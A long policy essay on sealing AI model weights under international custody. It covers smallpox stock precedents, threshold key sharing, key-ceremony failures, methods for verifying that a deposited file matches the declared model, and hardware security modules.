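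WHO first planned to dispose of both smallpox virus stocks in 1993. The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox* reports that pressure from the United States and other developed countries pushed the date back. According to WHO's *Smallpox*, the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, set a new date of June 1999 in 1996. That date passed too. The Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" for research. In 2005 the Assembly again put off destroying the virus, according to Tanne's *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (2005). Two years later it asked for a major review of the research, due in 2010. In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted more time, and Iran led the opposition. MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again* reports that the members agreed only to resume the discussion in 2014.

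Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus say scientists need it to study how it evolved and how it interacts with the immune system. They also point out that other stocks may exist. In 2014, staff at a laboratory in Maryland found six forgotten vials from the 1950s. Opponents reply that scientists already have the full genome sequence and that manufacturers can make vaccines without the live virus. Asher adds that a review commissioned by WHO in 2010 found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. WHO, however, notes that safer vaccines and specific treatments have been developed since eradication, and these also help against related diseases such as mpox.

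Advances in biology then made destruction less final. *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement, records that a WHO advisory group met in June 2015 to consider what synthetic biology meant for smallpox. In 2018 a team at the University of Alberta reported that it had recreated horsepox, a related virus, without a natural sample. Both sides of the debate over destroying the smallpox stocks could cite this result. If someone can remake smallpox, destroying the official stocks offers less protection, and governments have more reason to keep working on treatments. But scientists who can remake a virus also have less need to keep stocks of it.

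Retraining raises the same two arguments about weights. But virologists can destroy the virus and keep its genome sequence for research, although the sequence carries risks of its own. An AI developer can't do the same with a model, because the weights are already information, and anyone who has a readable copy has the model.

As of 2026, the laboratories are keeping the smallpox virus. WHO's advisory committee recommended this by consensus, for smallpox preparedness and work on mpox, and the World Health Assembly endorsed the recommendation in 2024. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives the next review as 2029, or sooner if needed.

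WHO sends independent experts to inspect each laboratory every two years. According to WHO, they usually come during the annual maintenance shutdown, when they can enter areas that are hard to reach while staff are handling live virus. They visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. At the CDC, WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan for further improvements. These inspections do not make WHO the custodian, and WHO stated in its 2017 report on the CDC that responsibility for safe storage remained with the laboratory. The two countries that pressed hardest to keep the virus also hold it, so they lose nothing when a decision is delayed.

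That makes the default rule important. The smallpox stocks survive unless the Assembly agrees to destroy them, and each failure to agree has extended a "temporary" arrangement. A treaty on weights could reverse this default by requiring the custodians to destroy their key shares on a fixed date unless the parties vote to continue. Under Finke's timetable, that vote would come after five years. A deadlock would leave the sealed copy permanently unreadable, but a depositor that expected a deadlock would have another reason to keep a hidden copy.

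## How would the weights be encrypted and the keys divided among states?

Custody preserves the declared copy of the weights, so the safety of custody depends on who can decrypt that copy. The mathematics of dividing a key among states is old and reliable. Real systems that divide keys this way have mostly had problems with jammed locks, bank vaults and people losing things.

For a store that any five of seven states can open, a machine would do the following:

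1. Draw a random 256-bit key.
2. Encrypt the weights with it, using a standard cipher such as AES-256.
3. Divide the key into seven key shares, any five of which can rebuild it.
4. Give one share to each state and publish a hash of every share.
5. Erase the key and the unencrypted weights from its own memory.

To open the store, five states would bring their shares to a similar machine, which would rebuild the key and decrypt the file. A single false share would produce a wrong key, and the states would need the hashes to tell who had cheated. This scheme does not show that the file is the declared model.

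### Shamir's secret sharing

The key could be divided using Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Cutting the key into five pieces would be less secure, because someone with four of them would have only about 51 of the 256 bits left to guess, which is within reach of ordinary computers.

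Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three states should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means replacing every result with its remainder after division by 11, so that only the numbers 0 to 10 occur. The dealer, who makes the shares, picks a random slope, here 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11).

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Each state receives a different point on the line:

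- State 1 gets (1, 10), because 7 + 3 = 10.
- State 2 gets (2, 2), because 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2.
- State 3 gets (3, 5), because 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5.

States 1 and 2 can find the slope by subtracting: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. States 2 and 3 find the same slope, 5 − 2 = 3, and go back two steps from x = 2 to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. States 1 and 3 are two steps apart, so they halve the difference between their shares. That difference is 5 − 10 = −5, or 6 modulo 11, which again gives a slope of 3 and a secret of 7.

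State 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add up to 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, or any other whole number up to 10 with the matching slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven possibilities are equally likely, just as they were before state 1 received its share. A faster computer therefore would not help state 1 find the secret.

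A real key needs a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ instead of 11. For a threshold of five, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that has four random coefficients. Five points determine the curve, but four leave every possible key equally likely. Each share is about as long as the key.

### Choosing the threshold

With a threshold of five out of seven, any five states can open the store together, and any three can block it by refusing. Raising the threshold makes theft harder and accidental loss more likely. The table assumes, for illustration, that each share has a 5% chance of being lost and a separate 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the other shares.

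| Threshold | States needed to block | Chance the key is unrecoverable | Chance thieves have enough shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5 | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 4.4% | 0.00001% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 30% | below 0.00001% |

The internet pioneer Steve Crocker described the same trade-off at ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), a meeting on the security of internet names. As he understood it, the people who chose such numbers were balancing two dangers, that key holders would conspire and that too few of them would be available.

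All these figures are optimistic because they assume the holders are independent. A war could put several holders out of reach at once, and five allies might hand over their shares together. Under a treaty, states could also block recovery deliberately by withholding their shares. A depositor that hopes to recover its model does not want three rivals to be able to refuse, or five other states to be able to open the store without its consent.

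A veto can prevent anyone from decrypting the file without the depositor. The machine picks a random number, gives it to the depositor, subtracts it from the key and divides only the result among the seven states. But the depositor can also make the file unreadable by losing or destroying its number. If two rivals each hold such a number, and each number and each of the seven shares has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance that the key becomes unrecoverable rises from 0.4% without vetoes to about 10%.

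### Who creates the key

Whoever controls the machine that creates the key could keep a copy, so the seven states would be guarding shares of a key that someone else already has. Distributed key generation avoids this by having the states create the key together, without a dealer. Each state secretly picks its own random line and sends every other state one point on it. Each state then adds the points it receives to one from its own line. The table shows this with three states, again modulo 11.

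| | Secret line | Point for state 1 | Point for state 2 | Point for state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| State 2 | 9 + 5x | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| State 3 | 5 + 8x | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The sums are the same three shares as before, and the secret is again 7, but nobody chose or knows it. State 1 knows only that it contributed 4. The total is random as long as at least one state picks its line at random and keeps it secret. Full versions of the protocol add checks to catch a state that sends points from different lines.

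The key must still exist whole for a moment, because a machine uses it to encrypt the weights. Public-key encryption, which uses one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, partly solves this problem. The states can jointly generate a public key that anyone may use and a private key that only ever exists as shares. The machine encrypts the weights with a new file key, encrypts that file key with the public key, and then erases the unencrypted file key. This suits a vault that keeps receiving new models, since the states don't have to meet for each deposit.

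The machine still handles the file key and the unencrypted weights, so all sides have to trust it no matter how they make the keys. A depositor that smuggled out the file key could secretly recover the weights if it also had the encrypted file. Custodians therefore have to guard the encrypted drives as well as the key shares, and should not let the depositor keep an encrypted backup.

### Replacing shares without re-encrypting

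Shares can go missing or leak over the decades that an agreement might last. The holders can replace all the shares without changing the encrypted file. To do this, they jointly generate a second random line that equals zero at x = 0, and each holder adds its point on that line to its share.

If the second line in the small example is 5x, its points are 5, 10 and 4. The shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9, which lie on the line 7 + 8x. The secret is still 7, but old shares no longer work with new ones. Combining (1, 10) from the old set with (2, 1) from the new set gives 8, so a thief who steals one share before a replacement and another after it cannot combine them to recover the secret. The holders can use a similar procedure to give shares to a new group of states or to change the threshold.

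Regular checks also prevent losses from building up. Suppose each of seven shares has a 1% chance per year of being lost. If nobody checks for thirty years, the chance that fewer than five shares remain is more than one in four. If the holders check every year and replace any missing shares, that chance falls to about 0.1% over the same period.

Replacing the shares protects the key only if the holders erase their old ones, because five old shares can still rebuild it. Holders cannot prove that they erased their shares, just as a depositor cannot prove that it deleted its model, although five holders would have to cheat instead of one. If the whole key leaks, new shares do not help. The custodians would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new key, and anyone with the leaked key could still read a stolen copy of the old encrypted file.

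### The root key of the internet

The best-documented system of this kind protects the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns internet names into numerical addresses. Computers check that an address is authentic by following a chain of digital signatures that begins with this key. IANA, part of the nonprofit ICANN, manages the key.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to take part in activating the device that holds the key. An encrypted backup, kept in case the devices fail, can be decrypted only with the participation of five of seven other people, the recovery key share holders. No person or organisation may ever hold the backup's complete decryption key.

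The two facilities are on opposite sides of the United States. Each has its own seven officers, and seven recovery holders bring the total to 21 people. They come from the internet's technical community and do not represent governments. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists two current recovery holders from the United States and one each from China, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand, and Trinidad and Tobago.

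About every three months, IANA holds a ceremony in which officers activate the root key to sign the keys for the coming period. An administrator follows a written script. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an internal witness records every departure from the script. A typical ceremony takes three to four hours.

Each officer holds only a key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, and the smart card that activates the device stays in the box. The policy prescribes the same PIN, 11223344, for all the cards. If officers cannot attend and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill the boxes open on camera. The three-of-seven rule therefore depends on locks and witnesses, and the operator could break it, though not easily in secret. But the recovery holders keep their own cards, so IANA cannot decrypt the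 backup without them. A vault for weights would need this second arrangement because it is meant to stop the operator as well as outsiders.

Both arrangements have had problems. In February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff found that a safe in California would not open. A locksmith took two full working days to drill out the lock, according to The Register (2020), and the ceremony was delayed by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers at home. While IANA was weighing its options, Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that opening the deposit boxes without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Four officers then sent their box keys to IANA's staff, who acted in their place, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The staff produced signatures covering nine months instead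 of the usual three, in case the next ceremony could not take place either.

One recovery share was hard to find after its holder, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, died in April 2021. He had kept its location secret, as the role required, even from his family. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, told the ICANN workshop that the search took many months. It ended when the family flew to New York and had a bank drill open a deposit box, which held the share, still in its sealed bag from 2010.

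IANA could have managed without it. Davies said that recovery took four shares, although the 2025 policy gives the number as five. But issuing a new set would have required all the holders to travel during the pandemic. They had not met since 2010, and nobody had tested their cards since then. Each year they confirm that they still have the cards. According to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, they typically do this by sending a photograph of the share with a secret phrase. The photograph doesn't show whether the card still works or whether anyone has copied it.

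IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) reported that the manufacturer of the devices holding the root key was leaving the business and that the devices could not export the key to another company's product. ICANN therefore had to create a new root key. It switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, as planned, although JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, mentions reports that some systems were affected.

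Several of IANA's disaster plans end with making a new signing key to replace the old one. States could not recover sealed weights this way, because a new encryption key cannot open a file encrypted with the old one. If the key shares were locked inside a discontinued type of device, the model would be lost when the last working devices failed. States would do better to store the shares in a simple format that any machine can read, even though this makes them easier to copy.

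### An election lost with its key

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its election because one of three trustees had lost their part of the decryption key. The system needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the society as calling the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

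The IACR opened a second election on 21 November, five days after voting closed in the first (IACR 2025). Turner reports that the society replaced the trustee, wrote clearer procedures and lowered the threshold to two of three trustees. Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent, and one suggested a threshold of three of five.

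If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a share, a key that requires all three of three shares becomes unrecoverable about 14% of the time, and a key that requires any two of three about 0.7%. Requiring three of five shares lowers the figure to about 0.1%, and two trustees still cannot decrypt anything. Extra trustees add little burden, so a treaty has no good reason to require every share. When the IACR could not decrypt its election results, it could ask its members to vote again, but a state whose model became unreadable would have to retrain it.

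### Dividing the file or dividing the key

The closest published proposal for dividing control of a model among states is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). It sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each founder, and decryption would require two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The aim is to stop the United States from seizing the project's data centres and keeping the model for itself. MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and expects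 many of the details to be wrong.

The main text does not make clear whether the founders would receive parts of the encrypted file or of its key. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the same text, suggests Shamir's method or something similar, which could work for either. For a 2-terabyte model and nine founders, the options look like this:

| Method | Each state stores | States needed | What one part reveals |
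|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the unencrypted file into pieces | 222 GB | 9 | a ninth of the weights |
| Apply Shamir's method to the whole file | 2 TB | 6 | nothing |
| Encrypt the file, divide the key | 32 bytes | 6, plus access to the file | nothing |
| Encrypt the file, divide both | 333 GB and 32 bytes | 6 | nothing without the key |

Cutting up the unencrypted file is the weakest method. A state that collected eight of the nine pieces could probably retrain the missing part for much less than the cost of training the whole model. Applying Shamir's method to the whole file is extremely secure, and 18 terabytes of storage is cheap, but inspectors would have to visit nine large stores.

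Dividing only the key leaves the encrypted file in one place, where it is easy to inspect but also easy to seize or bomb. Additional vaults would reduce the risk of destruction. The fourth method divides the encrypted file into pieces, with enough redundancy that any six can restore it. No single country then hosts the whole file, and thieves who obtain the key still have to collect six bulky pieces. For sealed custody, dividing the key is simplest, and dividing the file as well makes sense if the parties cannot agree on a host.

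MacAskill's threshold also differs from the plan's voting rules. Releasing the weights would be a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52%, so it could always block a release. But the other eight founders could supply the six shares needed to decrypt the weights without it. If the treaty gives a state a veto, decryption has to require that state's share, or the other states can ignore the veto.

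The plan also has a weakness that sealed custody avoids, because shares protect stored weights much better than weights in use. MacAskill wants the project to use its model, so the chips running it would hold decrypted weights. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, so American forces might find a readable copy there, however carefully the founders guarded their shares. The plan also gives every founder's leadership access to kill switches for the data centres, though MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept this.

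### Encryption that has to last for decades

Anyone who copies the encrypted file today can keep it until better computers can break the encryption, and replacing the vault's key in the meantime would not protect that copy. The root key is less exposed to this problem because replacing it before anyone can break it keeps future signatures safe. Its policy calls for a 2,048-bit RSA key, a common type of public key, strong enough for an expected five years of use.

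A large quantum computer could break RSA and the other most widely used public-key methods with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. AES-256 would be much less vulnerable, because the best known quantum search would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Shamir's method would be unaffected, because any set of shares smaller than the required number contains no information about the key.

The weak point is therefore the public-key step, if the design has one. Newer public-key methods, many of them based on mathematical structures called lattices, are meant to resist quantum computers, but sharing decryption among several holders is harder with them. Cini, Lai and Woo list drawbacks of existing lattice schemes for shared decryption in an abstract published by IACR (2025). In some schemes, the messages that holders must send grow very quickly with the number of holders or the threshold. Others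 are proven secure only against restricted kinds of attack. Message size would hardly matter with seven states, but the limited security proofs might.

A vault that takes in a few models and then stays shut does not need public keys. The states can jointly generate the shares of an AES key, send them by courier to the encrypting machine and have their representatives watch it erase the key. This is less convenient, but it makes it much less likely that someone could steal the encrypted weights and eventually decrypt them.

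### Destroying shares to delete the model

If rebuilding the key requires five of seven shares and three holders destroy theirs, only four shares remain and nobody can rebuild it. Every copy of the encrypted file, including any that thieves have taken, then becomes permanently unreadable. This has the same effect as deleting the encrypted weights, without anyone having to find every drive.

Destroying the key shares would also give the other states more confidence than a depositor's claim to have erased its own files. Suppose all seven holders promise to destroy their shares, and each has a 20% chance of secretly keeping a copy. If they decide independently, the chance that five or more shares survive, enough to rebuild the key, is about 0.5%. If the shares have ever been replaced, the holders would have to destroy every old set as well, because old shares can also rebuild the key. Inspectors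 could also shred the encrypted drives.

If decryption requires five of seven shares, any three holders can also delete the model by destroying theirs, whatever the treaty permits. Their governments could later reverse a refusal to open the store, but not the destruction of the shares. The depositor therefore relies on at least five states to keep their shares safe for as long as it hopes to recover the model.

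## How would inspectors know that the sealed file is the declared model?

Encrypted weights look like random noise to anyone without the key, so custodians could guard a drive without knowing what is on it. A depositor could hand over last year's weaker model, a copy with some of its weights scrambled, or a file of random numbers, and keep the declared model.

A depositor can cheat by handing over the real weights and keeping a hidden copy, which no check on the deposited file can detect. But it may prefer to deposit a fake, because real weights in a vault might one day leak to a rival. Checking the file forces the depositor to hand over the real weights and take that risk. If the file fails the check, inspectors also learn that the real weights are probably still somewhere else.

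Inspectors need a way to confirm that the sealed file is the declared model without seeing its contents. They could check directly by opening the file and using the model, but the depositor will not allow this, because anyone who can read the weights can copy them.

### Publishing a hash while the model is in service

The easiest precaution is for the developer to publish the hash of its weights while customers are still using the model. Inspectors can later compare it with the hash of the deposited file. An early hash is more trustworthy because a developer has little reason to publish the hash of a fake before anyone has proposed an agreement.

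A developer could publish the hash of an old model and run a new one. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could already cut costs without customers noticing, such as using a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely or skipping layers. A depositor could use the same tricks to mislead inspectors.

A service may also run several versions of one model, and each version has its own hash. Song's design therefore has the provider commit to the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing each word.

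### Rerunning past answers

Inspectors can connect the hash to the service by rerunning old conversations on the deposited weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The inspectors' machine would feed a recorded conversation into the deposited model and check, at each position, whether it produces the same next token.

The recordings of the declared model's answers have to come from someone other than the depositor, which could otherwise generate them with a fake model. Inspectors could collect their own by asking questions through ordinary customer accounts. If the depositor used the model only in-house, they would have no independent recordings.

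The same weights can give different answers to the same prompt because results vary with the software, the number of requests a chip handles together and the order in which it adds numbers (Solberg, 2026, *Sable*). Solberg compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, with a version whose weights were rounded to 8 bits. The two chose the same next token at 95.5% of positions. A few mismatches therefore do not prove fraud, but inspectors who accept them might also accept a close variant of the declared model.

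Comparing the model's internal numbers is more precise. *TOPLOC* condenses a model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculation, into a compact summary. In tests, it detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without false alarms, and it worked across different types of chip. Checking a summary requires the weights, so customers can't do it, but a machine in a sealed room could. The developer's servers would have to record the summaries while the model is in service.

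Inspectors should choose which answers to rerun only after the depositor has committed to the file. Otherwise the depositor could supply a program that looks up stored answers. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, chooses its samples using a random number generated after the scientist commits, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, has 400.7 billion weights but uses only 16.15 billion per token, about 4%. A depositor could scramble an expert that ordinary conversations seldom use, and a few hundred reruns might not reveal the change. The machine should therefore keep drawing recorded answers to rerun until every expert has been used in a good number of them.

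All this requires a computer that can read the weights and that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues include small clusters that both sides can physically secure in their list of things that still have to be built. Both were discussing the larger task of checking what whole data centres have been computing. For a deposit, one room with about 32 H100 chips would be enough to load a 2-terabyte model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research group FAR.AI, gives a more optimistic assessment, that proving which version of a model is running is tractable with current methods.

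### Proving a computation without showing the weights

Cryptographic proofs would let inspectors check a model's answers without a shared computer. The depositor commits to its weights, runs the model on its own machines and generates a proof that the committed weights produced a particular output. Anyone can check the proof without the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

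Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick. It suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The table compares FlashProve with Solberg's system, Sable, and with zkLLM, a 2024 system. The zkLLM figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the FlashProve figure from Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*. The hardware differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

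| System | Weights in the model | Time to make one proof | What the proof covers | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 s | one run of the model | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 4,096 tokens | no |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 58.8 s | one token after a 1,024-token prompt | yes |

According to Song, FlashProve takes about 71 to 93 times as long as processing the prompt. That is far too slow for everyday use of a chatbot, but a depositor has to pass the check only once. At 58.8 seconds each, 300 proofs would take one H100 about five hours. Sable is less suitable for closed models because, by Solberg's calculation, about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights.

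The proofs are weaker evidence when inspectors use them to check old answers, because FlashProve and Sable prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Models normally calculate with rounded decimals. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chose a different token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Inspectors would therefore have to count matches over many positions and know how often a weaker related model would match. Song has designed proofs for the calculation that providers actually run. But at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

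A proof of this kind also does not show what is on the encrypted drive, though in principle the depositor could prove that too. Solberg built a component that proves steps of BLAKE3, a hash function that processes a file in 64-byte blocks, at 2.8 microseconds per step. A 2-terabyte file has about 31 billion blocks, so proving its hash would take one graphics card roughly a day, plus some overhead that Solberg has not yet measured. Proving the encryption as well might take a similar time. No such proof for a whole model has been found, so for now the parties would need a trusted machine to encrypt the file.

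### Replaying parts of the training

If a model has never been in public service, inspectors can look at how the developer made it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that repeating the whole training run is unworkable, because it would take as much computing as the original and small differences between chips would change the result. A dishonest developer might also invent a false training history that ends in the weights being inspected.

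*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed replaying only parts of the training run, an approach it called proof of training data. The developer hands over its data, its code and the checkpoints it saved during training. The verifier picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training from the start of each, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved checkpoint.

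A test that needs less computing covers the other stretches of training. Choi and colleagues found that a model temporarily fits the data it has just seen unusually well, so a genuine checkpoint should do best on the data that came immediately before it. An invented checkpoint would normally lack this pattern. The developer also has to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, which prevents it from choosing starting weights close to the final weights it wants. The checks add as little as 1.3% to the computing used for training. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods are not provably robust. They also assume that the verifier is allowed to see the weights and the data.

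Several groups have since worked on these weaknesses:

- Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the drift between chips by fixing the order of every calculation. Anyone can replay any step of their training run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. The model has 1.6 billion weights, and training it took about five times as long as it would have with standard software.
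- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record a short digest of the weights at every step and replay a few steps at random. On models of up to 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time. The fast version relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computer that the developer must be unable to alter, which is a lot to assume about a state.
- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs and covers models of up to 13 billion weights. Committing to the weights alone takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion, so at that rate a trillion weights would take about a day and a half.

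None of this work involves a model close to frontier size. If the lowest compute overhead that Choi and colleagues found also held for Grok 4, the check would use about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or two and a half months on 1,000 H100s. That is more than six times the MIRI draft's limit for a new training run, so a treaty with that limit might need to exempt its own inspectors. Developers of existing models may not have kept the necessary records. Baker and colleagues also say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is an unsolved problem.

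Replaying past answers is therefore the better check for any model that has had customers. Replaying training is mainly useful for future models, if developers start keeping the records before training begins.

### One deposit from start to finish

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion weights, stored in a 2-terabyte file. The procedure below combines the parts described so far, and nobody is known to have carried it out.

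1. In January, while the model is in service, the developer publishes the hash of the file and of its settings. Its servers start attaching an activation summary to every answer.
2. By the end of June, inspectors have asked 100,000 questions through ordinary accounts. They keep the answers and the summaries.
3. In July the developer withdraws the model and brings the file to a room without outside connections. A machine that both sides have examined computes the hash, which matches the one from January.
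4. Each side contributes a random number, and together the two numbers select 300 of the recorded answers. The machine reruns them and reports only "match" or "no match". All 300 match.
5. The machine draws more answers until every expert in the model has taken part in enough of them.
6. Two machines, one from each side, check the hash again and encrypt the file with the same key and the same starting value. An ordinary cipher then gives identical results, so the two encrypted files must have the same hash. If one machine has encrypted something else, the hashes will differ.
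7. The states divide the key and seal the encrypted drives. They destroy every machine that has held readable weights.

If 1% of the recorded answers had come from a different model, the chance that all 300 reruns would match is only about 5%. Only 300 bits of information leave the room, one for each verdict, compared with 16 trillion bits in the file.

A developer could still defeat the procedure by planning ahead. It could give its customers a weaker model, publish that model's hash and keep a better, undeclared model for itself. Every check would pass, because the deposited file would be the declared model.

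### How nuclear inspectors faced the same conflict

A state that promises to dismantle a warhead could present a dummy and keep the real one. Inspectors could detect this by measuring the object's radiation, but detailed measurements would reveal how the warhead works. The owner wants to keep that secret, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping other countries build such weapons. Many IAEA inspectors come from those countries.

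Engineers responded with the information barrier, a system in which detectors and a computer examine the object inside a shielded enclosure and inspectors see only a green or red light. The owner has to be sure that no other information leaks out, while the inspectors need to know that nobody has rigged the light to turn green, which is difficult when they aren't allowed to see the measurements.

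The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed this approach in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. It was meant to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while the plutonium still had its secret shape. The equipment would check whether the container held plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a similar system measuring a real weapon component behind an information barrier. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov later built a device to check these three attributes and demonstrated it in 2009.

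Checking an item's attributes proves less than confirming its identity. Any sufficiently heavy lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass an attribute check, even if it had never been in a weapon. The equivalent for a model would be a test in a sealed room that shows a green light if the model scores above a certain threshold, and a developer could train a weaker model to do well on that test.

Inspectors can instead compare the object with a template, which is an object that everyone accepts as genuine. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this without revealing the design of either object. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through at each point. Those counts would normally form a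 picture of the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with the difference between a fixed total and the count expected from a genuine warhead.

Suppose the total is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 400 neutrons through to one detector. The owner preloads 600, so the detector ends at about 1,000. Every other detector does too, so the inspectors see a blank picture. A dummy that lets 700 neutrons through would bring the first detector to 1,300.

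The owner could hide the dummy by preloading 300 instead. To prevent this, the inspectors also measure the template and choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object. If the false set is placed behind the template, the count stops at 700 and reveals the fraud. A cheat has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round and about a 0.1% chance over ten.

The 2014 paper tested the method in computer simulations. In 2016 Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico reported an experiment with real neutrons in which the method distinguished between arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. They did not use a warhead. The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so no electronics can store the secret picture. No equivalent detector exists for model weights, because only a computer can read them.

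A genuine template is easier to find for a model than for a warhead. Warhead inspectors need a first object that is certainly genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a missile on duty. Model inspectors can use the developer's public service as the template, because a developer that gives its customers a fake for months loses business.

None of the nuclear methods became a permanent system. In September 2002 the three parties to the Trilateral Initiative declared its technical task complete, but the United States and Russia never signed an agreement to place material under it. They had not settled who would pay or which material to include, and new governments in both countries were less interested in the project. American and Russian arms treaties have limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads without requiring either side to prove that a dismantled object was a real warhead, so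 inspectors have never needed the equipment to check this.

A model's hash, recorded answers and activation summaries have to be collected while it is in service, so developers would need to start before a treaty requires it. Nuclear negotiators, by contrast, could put off verification because the plutonium would still be there to measure years later.

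## What hardware would hold the weights, and how far can it be trusted?

A vault could store weights that nobody runs until the agreement ends. It could also let people run the model under supervision, for instance to investigate an accident. Equipment already on sale can do most of what storage requires. Supervised use is much harder, because a running model's weights have to be readable on some chip and its answers have to leave the building.

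### Storing weights that never run

The vault needs no cable to the outside world because nobody sends questions to a sealed model. Retrieval can also be slow, since states that want the model back can wait a few weeks. The drives hold only encrypted data, so only the 32-byte key shares must stay secret. Inspectors mainly have to make sure that nobody removes, swaps or destroys the drives, and seals and cameras like the IAEA's can help with that.

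A secret that small fits in a hardware security module (HSM), a small computer in a protective case. The HSM creates, stores and uses keys inside the case, so they never have to leave it in readable form. HSMs hold the internet's root key.

The US standard for such devices is FIPS 140-3, set out in *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has four levels, and the higher ones require a better case and stricter controls. The cryptography is identical at all four, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the latest edition of the international standard behind FIPS 140-3. The table combines a summary by the security company atsec (2019) with the plainer descriptions in NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which NIST later retired.

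| Level | Physical protection | What happens when someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | Opaque cover, with seals or pick-resistant locks | The damage shows |
| 3 | Strong case or coating, with sensors on covers and doors | The device erases its keys |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device, and protection against deliberately caused faults | The device erases its keys, wherever the intruder cuts in |

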